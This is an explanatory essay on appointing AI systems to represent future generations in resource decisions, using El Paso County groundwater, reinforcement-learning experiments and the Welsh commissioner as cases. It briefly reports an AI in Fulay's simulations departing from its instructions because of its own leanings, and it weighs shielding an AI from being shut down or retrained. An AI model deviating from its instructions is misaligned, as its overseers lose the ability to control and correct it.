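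Klockmann and colleagues conclude that developers should give such systems explicit moral rules instead of relying on imitation. Developers could also choose more carefully which behavior an AI learns from. In the pool game, 32% of people acted selfishly when they took individually, but only 12% did when they voted. An AI trained on people's votes on groundwater rules might therefore learn to give later residents more weight than one trained on how much water people pump.

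### An AI that sets the rules

An AI can also change how people behave by changing the rules. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) had an AI manage a shared pool that starts with 200 units. In each round, the AI decides how much, if anything, to give each of four players. Players keep what they want and return the rest to the pool, where the returned amount grows by 40%. If the AI hands out all 200 units and the players return a share f, the pool next holds 1.4 × 200 × f units. The pool therefore stays full if they return at least about 71%, so they can keep about 29% in every round.

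The difficulty is getting people to return enough. If the pool is always divided equally, someone who returns nothing still gets a full share next time. If each player's share is proportional to what they last returned, someone who returns nothing even once gets nothing in every later round, because they never again have anything to return.

To find something better, the researchers first recorded several hundred games among real people and trained neural networks to imitate the players. The AI then practiced on these simulated players through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which its score was the players' total earnings. Finally, the researchers tested the AI on 40 groups of real people and compared it with three fixed rules, each also tested on 40 groups.

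Under equal division, only 5% of games lasted all 40 rounds. A half-and-half mixture of equal and proportional shares raised that to 30%. Under proportional division, 60% of games lasted, but at least one of the four players had always dropped out. When the AI divided the resources, 65% of games lasted, and in more than half of those nobody had dropped out. Players earned about 150% more in total with the AI than under proportional division, the best of the fixed rules. Their earnings were also more equal, with a Gini coefficient (a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1) of just over 0.2, compared with almost 0.4.

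The AI divided the pool unequally when it was low and more equally when it was full. It cut off players who returned nothing, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer to bring them back. Koster and colleagues turned the main part of this into a rule that they could explain to players. It divides a fraction w of the pool equally and the rest in proportion to what each player last returned, where

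w = (pool / 200)^22

When the pool is full, everyone gets the same amount. At 190 units the rule divides about a third of the pool equally, at 180 about a tenth, and at 150 almost none. In a further experiment, this rule earned players about as much as the AI did, with less inequality. A retrained version of the AI later earned players somewhat more than the rule did, but again with more inequality. Players thought the simple rule was fairer and easier to understand, and said they would rather play under it again. The comparison was a little unfair to the AI, because the researchers explained how the rule worked but told players only the AI's goal.

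This suggests that an AI could help El Paso County design a pumping rule. The commissioners could then read, debate and enforce the rule themselves, without giving an AI authority over anybody's well.

However, the experiment had no separate generations. The same four people returned units to the pool and drew on it in the next round, so the AI could reward them for restraint and punish them for greed. It could not have done this on behalf of people in 2126, who have nothing to give or withhold. Whatever remained in the pool at the end of a game was lost and did not count toward the score, although the remainder is what matters to the household of 2126. An AI of this kind might be good at dividing a yearly volume of groundwater, but somebody would still have to set that volume with later residents in mind.

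### People who speak for the future

Other researchers have kept the decision with the group but appointed someone to speak for future generations. The Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo calls this approach Future Design. Saijo writes, in an account published by the Future Design Research Center, that it began at a dinner in Massachusetts in March 2012, when someone remarked that Saijo's solution to another kind of social dilemma left out future people. Saijo suggested that someone play an imaginary future generation and negotiate with the present one.

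In the first experiment, groups of three students took turns deciding how much money to share. The first group could divide either 3,600 yen or 2,700 yen, and if it took the larger sum, both of the next group's options shrank by 900 yen. According to the summary in *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax* (Kuo, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 28% of ordinary groups chose the smaller, sustainable sum, compared with 60% of groups in which one member was instructed to speak for later groups.

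Part of this increase came from giving one of the three seats to a spokesperson for future generations. But the other two members also favored the sustainable sum more often, at 54% by the end of the discussion, compared with 28% of people in ordinary groups. The spokespeople's own pay depended on what the present group took, and 10 of the 33 who stated a final view favored the larger sum. An AI would have no such financial stake, so it might follow its instructions more reliably, although its own leanings could still lead it to depart from them, as happened in Fulay's voting simulations. The experiment was also small, with 60 groups in 12 sequences, and each group could see what earlier groups in its sequence had chosen.

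Imagining the future can lead people to choose more sustainably even when no one speaks for future generations. In *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* (Shahen, Kotani and Saijo, 2021), participants first put themselves in the next generation's place, then returned to the present to decide. According to Kuo and colleagues, this made them about 16% more likely to choose the sustainable option.

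In 2021 Kuo's team surveyed 950 people in Taiwan about ways to cut carbon emissions and had half of them answer as members of a future generation. This raised the probability of choosing a carbon tax over the existing scheme, which had none, by 11%. However, nobody had to pay the tax they chose, and people might have chosen differently if they did. In another study that Kuo's team reviews, the same technique did not make people more willing to donate to environmental organizations. In Bangladesh it had a significant effect in rural areas but little in cities.

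*Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* reports two experiments with more than 3,000 participants in total, one of which involved Japanese and Chinese nationality. People chose more sustainably when they thought members of their own group would benefit later, and more selfishly when they thought outsiders would. Residents of El Paso County might therefore save less water if they expected newcomers' descendants to use it. An AI instructed to represent whoever lives there in 2126 could speak for those descendants too, but the commissioners might be less willing to listen if they saw them as outsiders.

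### An AI in the spokesperson's seat

None of these experiments has an AI bid, bargain or speak for people who do not yet exist. In his 2025 review, Hauser noted that research on human-AI interaction had not yet focused on dilemmas between generations. Two studies from 2026 each address half of the problem. Kuo's respondents spoke for the future without an AI. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) examines whether an AI planner can sustain cooperation when each participant is also a local pool. This is closer to the situation of neighbors with wells, but the planner divides resources among the participants and does not represent future people.

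Hauser cites a study in which AI-generated pictures of American cities without cars increased support for a hypothetical transport bill, so AI-generated pictures of a dry well in 2126 might influence the commissioners. But he also cites evidence that people cooperate less once they learn that their partner is an AI. A county would have to disclose that its representative was an AI, which might make it less effective than human spokespeople were.

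So far, the evidence favors changing the rules over adding a well-meaning player. Binding votes saved every pool in Hauser's main test, and Koster's AI sustained a shared resource better than any of the fixed rules it was first compared with. As Hauser noted, AI players have not done anything comparable. The games differ too much to compare effect sizes directly, and a bad rule, such as equal division, achieves little. Future Design is a partial exception, because adding one spokesperson changed many decisions. But the spokesperson sat in the group and helped decide, so the result is only limited evidence that an AI bidder or an outside consultant would have a similar effect.

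A more direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could repeat the pool game with an AI that takes one of the five shares, speaks before the vote, or sets the limit. They could recruit each later group only after the earlier one had finished, so that the AI had to predict what the later group would want. Members of that group could then judge how well the AI had represented them.

Even this would leave out much of the real task's difficulty. In a similar game in *Neural mechanisms underlying interindividual differences in intergenerational sustainable behavior*, the "next generation" was four people who came in about seven days later. They had grown up in the same world as the earlier players and were already alive, so nothing those players did could affect whether they were born.

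## Who could appoint the AI and who could overrule it?

Voters in El Paso County choose their commissioners, which political theorists call authorization. They can also watch what the commissioners do and vote them out, which is called accountability. The household of 2126 could neither authorize an AI representative nor hold it accountable, and it could not tell the AI what it wanted. Zwarthoed explains that critics therefore conclude that nobody can represent future people politically, at least in the usual sense.

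Courts regularly appoint guardians for infants, who cannot choose or dismiss them, so someone can act legitimately for people who never agreed to it. But an AI representing future generations would be harder to supervise than a guardian. If a guardian spends a child's inheritance, a relative may notice, a judge with no stake in the money can remove the guardian, and the child can sue after growing up. By the time the residents of 2126 can complain, everyone involved in this year's decision will be dead. Neutral judges are also harder to find. A judge from Ohio might be neutral about the Denver Basin, but everyone alive has a stake in how much carbon dioxide the present generation may emit.

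Zwarthoed has a better answer, drawn from the work of the political scientist Jane Mansbridge. When people hire judges, professors and nannies, they rely less on the threat of punishment than on finding someone who already wants to do the job well. This approach suits an AI in one respect, because the county could test it on thousands of past decisions before appointing it. But living people would still choose the AI. According to *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations* (Rose, 2024), a public body can formally represent future people only if a parliament or government recognizes it and gives it regular access to decisions. This means that politicians decide whether to have a representative who is supposed to criticize them.

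### Guardians for unborn heirs

Courts already appoint people to speak for the unborn in some property disputes. Suppose a California rancher leaves land in trust for a son to use until the son dies, and then for the son's grandchildren. The son, who has no grandchildren yet, wants to sell the water rights. Legal Planet's *Appointing Guardians to Represent Future Generations* quotes a state law that lets the judge appoint someone to argue for the future grandchildren, because it covers people "not in being". Courts use this power only when the interests of living and future heirs conflict.

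A guardian who represents a trust's future heirs has a narrow job, because the guardian speaks in only one case, the trust document sets out what the heirs should get, and the judge decides. An AI could do much of the guardian's work without any new political power. For instance, if a county put water rights in trust for future residents, an AI could help their guardian show how a proposed sale would affect those residents.

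The philosopher Kristian Skagen Ekeli would extend guardianship to public disputes. Anyone who cares about later generations could ask a national or international court to appoint a guardian who could bring a case on those generations' behalf. According to Legal Planet, the California law might conceivably cover such disputes, perhaps over water rights that climate change could make worthless, though this may be too broad a reading. A guardian can enforce only existing law, so one who sued a Colorado landowner merely for pumping the yearly allowance would probably lose.

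### Commissioners and ombudsmen

Some governments have created permanent offices to speak for future generations. Rose searched the world's liberal democracies and found 25 public bodies that had done this since 1993, of which 16 still existed. Nearly all could give advice and publish recommendations, but only four had any power to force politicians to respond.

| Body | Years | Notable power | What became of it |
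|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's Commissioner for Future Generations | 2001–2005 | Delay legislation | Nobody refilled the post |
| Hungary's Ombudsman for Future Generations | 2008–2011 | Go to court | A deputy with less power took over |
| Belgium's Federal Council for Sustainable Development | Since 1997 | Make the government explain why it rejects a recommendation | Still exists |
| Wales's Future Generations Commissioner | Since 2016 | Investigate public bodies | Still exists |

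To choose Israel's commissioner for future generations, a public committee nominated at least two experts who had stayed out of politics for two years, and the speaker of parliament picked one with the agreement of a parliamentary committee. The commissioner, Shlomo Shoham, reviewed and initiated dozens of bills. He said he tried to keep the widest range of choices open for later generations rather than determine what they would want. The careful selection and modest aim did not protect the office, which stopped working but formally existed long afterward.

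Rose scored each body's formal powers out of 21. The two highest scorers, in Israel and Hungary, both ended amid political quarrels and changes of government, and Hungary's ombudsman ended even though the constitution provided for it. Hungary now has a deputy commissioner, who can reach the government only through a superior. The four lowest scorers no longer exist either. Rose suggests that politicians saw the strong bodies as rivals without much legitimacy and the weak ones as unnecessary. This is plausible, but 25 cases are too few to separate the effect of a body's powers from that of its country's politics, and one of the weak bodies was only a stopgap until Wales created its present commissioner.

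An AI representative would most resemble the independent expert guardians, which have the worst survival record. Only four of the nine still exist, compared with eight of the ten councils that bring together businesses, unions, environmental groups and others. Rose thinks these councils may last because they have roots in many parts of society. An AI would have no such roots unless the county gave it a council of its own.

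### Wales in 2026

Minnis (2026) explains in *The Well-being of Future Generations Act* that government ministers appoint the Welsh commissioner for seven years, after consulting a committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. The commissioner monitors 55 public bodies, including the ministers. The office's strongest power is a formal investigation called a section 20 review. Minnis writes that public bodies must take all reasonable steps to follow the commissioner's recommendations, but the present commissioner, Derek Walker, says that after a review they only have to respond.

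Walker said his was "the weakest type of Commissioner role" in evidence for the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Fit for the Future?* (2026). Witnesses told the committee that nobody had successfully used the law to challenge a public body's decision. Ministers also control Walker's budget, and new accounting rules stop him from saving money for reviews. His predecessor completed only two. In March the committee recommended that the next government consider letting the commissioner go to court and having the Senedd, rather than ministers, appoint the commissioner and fund the office. Two academics cited Israel as a warning against making commissioners too powerful.

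The commissioner's office has had some influence. In a written answer to the Senedd (2026), the government of the time said its work had helped bring about a 2023 duty on public bodies to buy goods and services responsibly. Ministers funded the office they were judging, but they had no obvious reason to exaggerate its effect on them.

The leader of Plaid Cymru became First Minister in May. In October Walker urged the new government not to "take Wales backwards" by reviving plans for an M4 relief road (Emily Price, 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*). The government went ahead with an 18-month study of road options, which could include a new motorway (Ames, 2026, *In search of the least best solution*). In November Walker called for a pause in approving AI data centers until Wales has national guidance and safeguards (Stephen Price, 2026,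 *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*). A countryside charity has since backed the call (Shipton, 2026, *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales*). Walker has also announced a third section 20 review, Project Ynni (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, 2026, *Section 20 Review*).

### Whose views would the AI express?

The foreword to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) is written in the voice of Ameerah, an imagined ten-year-old in 2050. She thanks the people of Wales for clean air and adds, "You said Cymru Can", which is the name of the commissioner's strategy. Readers can easily see that the commissioner's office invented her. But if an AI answered questions in Ameerah's voice at a public meeting, and had a plausible reply to every objection, people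 might believe they were hearing from the future rather than hearing the views of whoever built or chose the AI.

Careful selection could make this worse. Suppose five companies offer El Paso County an AI representative, and the county asks each system how much water the owner of the 100 acres should pump. They recommend 6, 8, 10, 12 and 25 acre-feet a year. Commissioners who favored growth could appoint the system that recommended 25 and truthfully say they had never interfered with its advice. Politicians choose sympathetic human experts too, but they cannot question a human candidate about every decision they expect to face, or retrain an expert who disappoints them.

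An AI with binding power raises a different objection, even if nobody has biased it. If it sets a charge of $1,100 an acre-foot and the golf course closes, the people who work there cannot vote the AI out. Zwarthoed discusses political theorist Ludvig Beckman's argument that our laws do not legally bind later generations, because those generations can change them. This is a good reason to give living people the final say on most laws, but a weaker one when the effects are permanent, since the residents of 2126 could repeal a pumping rule without getting any water back.

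How much power the AI should have also depends on why the county wants one. Zwarthoed distinguishes between an argument from justice and an argument from democracy. If the aim is a just division of resources between generations, the AI needs only enough power to bring that about, and advice is enough if the commissioners follow it. If the aim is to include everyone a decision affects, advice may not be enough, because future people would be entitled to a share of power. But equal votes for every future person would leave the living with almost no say, so even supporters of the democratic argument need a reason to give future people less than an equal vote.

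A binding charge could also lock in a mistaken forecast, because people would make investments that depend on the charge. A company might build a water-recycling plant because groundwater was expensive, and homeowners might pay more for houses because the charge had stopped new construction nearby. If the AI had overestimated how much future generations would need the aquifer, the company and the homeowners would still have a financial reason to defend the charge.

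County staff who understood groundwater might notice the mistake. But if an AI produced every forecast for 30 years, the staff who had built their own models would retire, and their successors might never learn how. The commissioners could still legally overrule the AI, but they would no longer be able to tell when they should.

### Four ways to limit its power

The county could let the AI publish advice, delay decisions, spend a limited budget or set a binding price.

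| Design | If someone biases the AI | What living voters lose | If its forecast is wrong | How the living can silence it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published advice | It misleads people, though others can dispute what it says | Nothing | Little harm unless officials follow it | Ignore it |
| Delaying veto | It stalls good projects | Time | The harm usually ends with the delay | Wait |
| Limited budget | It wastes money or pays its friends | The money they vote for it | The loss is mostly limited to the budget | Cut the budget |
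| Binding price | It can ruin or enrich well owners across the county | Control over the price until they repeal it | The harm lasts until someone corrects the price | Repeal the law |

Limiting the AI to advice is the safest design, though advice is also the easiest form of input to ignore. A modest improvement is to make the government give reasons for rejecting advice, as Belgium has done for almost 30 years. Under such a rule, the commissioners could still approve faster pumping, but they would have to explain in public why they thought the AI's estimate was wrong or why they accepted the harm. To do that, they would have to understand the estimate, which would help them keep their skills.

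Zwarthoed describes Ekeli's proposal for a delaying veto. All citizens would cast a second vote to elect representatives of future people to about 5% of the seats in a legislature. A large enough majority of these representatives could delay a harmful law for two years or until the next election. An AI could have the same power to delay the commissioners' decisions. If they wanted to replace the 300-year rule with the state's 100-year rule, a two-year delay would keep an extra 40 acre-feet under the 100 acres, only 1.3% of the total. The delay would matter more because it gave people time to object. A delay that lasted until an election would restrain the commissioners and leave the final decision to voters.

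However, a delay leaves the existing policy in place. It would not stop landowners who were already pumping too fast, and a mistaken AI could hold up a recycling plant that later residents needed.

With a budget of $11,000 a year, the AI could buy 10 acre-feet a year from willing sellers. Over ten years this would save 100 acre-feet, or 3.3% of the total, if other landowners did not pump more in response. Taxpayers would know in advance the most they could lose. Officials might steer the purchases toward landowners they liked, so the county would have to publish every purchase.

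A binding price could save far more water because it would apply to every well. But it is the worst of the four designs on every objection, because a biased AI could give away the most water, voters would have the least control, and officials would lose their skills fastest once they stopped making the daily decisions.

### Safeguards

Rival representatives would make it harder to choose a convenient answer. If the county had to publish all five systems' recommendations and start from the median, it would start from 10 acre-feet. Someone who bribed the developer of the most cautious system to make it recommend 25 would raise the median only to 12. But rivals may share faults. The four models that Daryani's team tested all tended to describe public opinion as it had been several years earlier, so their median would have been out of date too.

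The county could also require the AI to publish its assumptions, including whom it counts, how fast it expects the economy to grow and what discount rate it uses. A resident could then work out what the charge would be at a different rate. Publication would show how much of the answer depended on choices that any citizen could dispute, though it would not reveal a bias the system had picked up in training. To keep their skills, county staff could write down an estimate before seeing the AI's, and the county could continue paying for independent studies such as Lytle and Bader's.

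An expiry date would limit the harm from a bad forecast. Suppose that in 2036 the AI set a ten-year charge, and in 2040 cheap recycling made it pointless. The charge would end in 2046 even if the recycling company and the homeowners wanted to keep it. But if the AI's appointment also expired, the commissioners could remove the AI by doing nothing, much as Israel's commissioner disappeared when nobody refilled the post. It would be safer if each forecast and charge expired but the office continued, and the commissioners had a legal duty to obtain a new forecast.

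### The power to ignore it

The commissioners need to be able to overrule the AI because it may be faulty, but they will be most tempted to do so when its advice is expensive. Suppose it makes five recommendations, which would cost living residents $1,000, $5,000, $20,000, $100,000 and $1 million, and each would save future residents twice what it cost. Commissioners who rejected anything above $50,000 would follow the AI's advice in three cases out of five, but future residents would get only about 2% of the possible savings.

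Zwarthoed discusses a similar difficulty. If living people care too little about the future, they cannot be trusted to choose a representative for it, and if they care enough, they do not need one. The philosopher Karsten Klint Jensen named this problem after Baron Münchhausen, who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. Zwarthoed replies that having a representative may itself change what people care about. The Future Design experiments, in which a spokesperson swayed the rest of the group, give this some support. People may also care about the future in general but give way in particular cases. For example, a county board may find it easier to promise 20 years of restraint than to turn down a developer next week.

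A board in that position could limit its own power to shut down or alter the AI. It could fund the AI for ten years at a time and let a court decide whether to retrain or replace it. The commissioners could still reject any recommendation, but they could not respond to one by cutting off the AI's funding or changing the AI themselves. The Senedd committee proposed taking control of the Welsh commissioner's appointment and funding away from ministers for a similar reason. Such protections can fail, as they did in Hungary, and they would also make a faulty AI harder to stop. The county could therefore make it very hard to abolish an AI that only gives advice, because bad advice does little damage, but easy to suspend one that sets charges.
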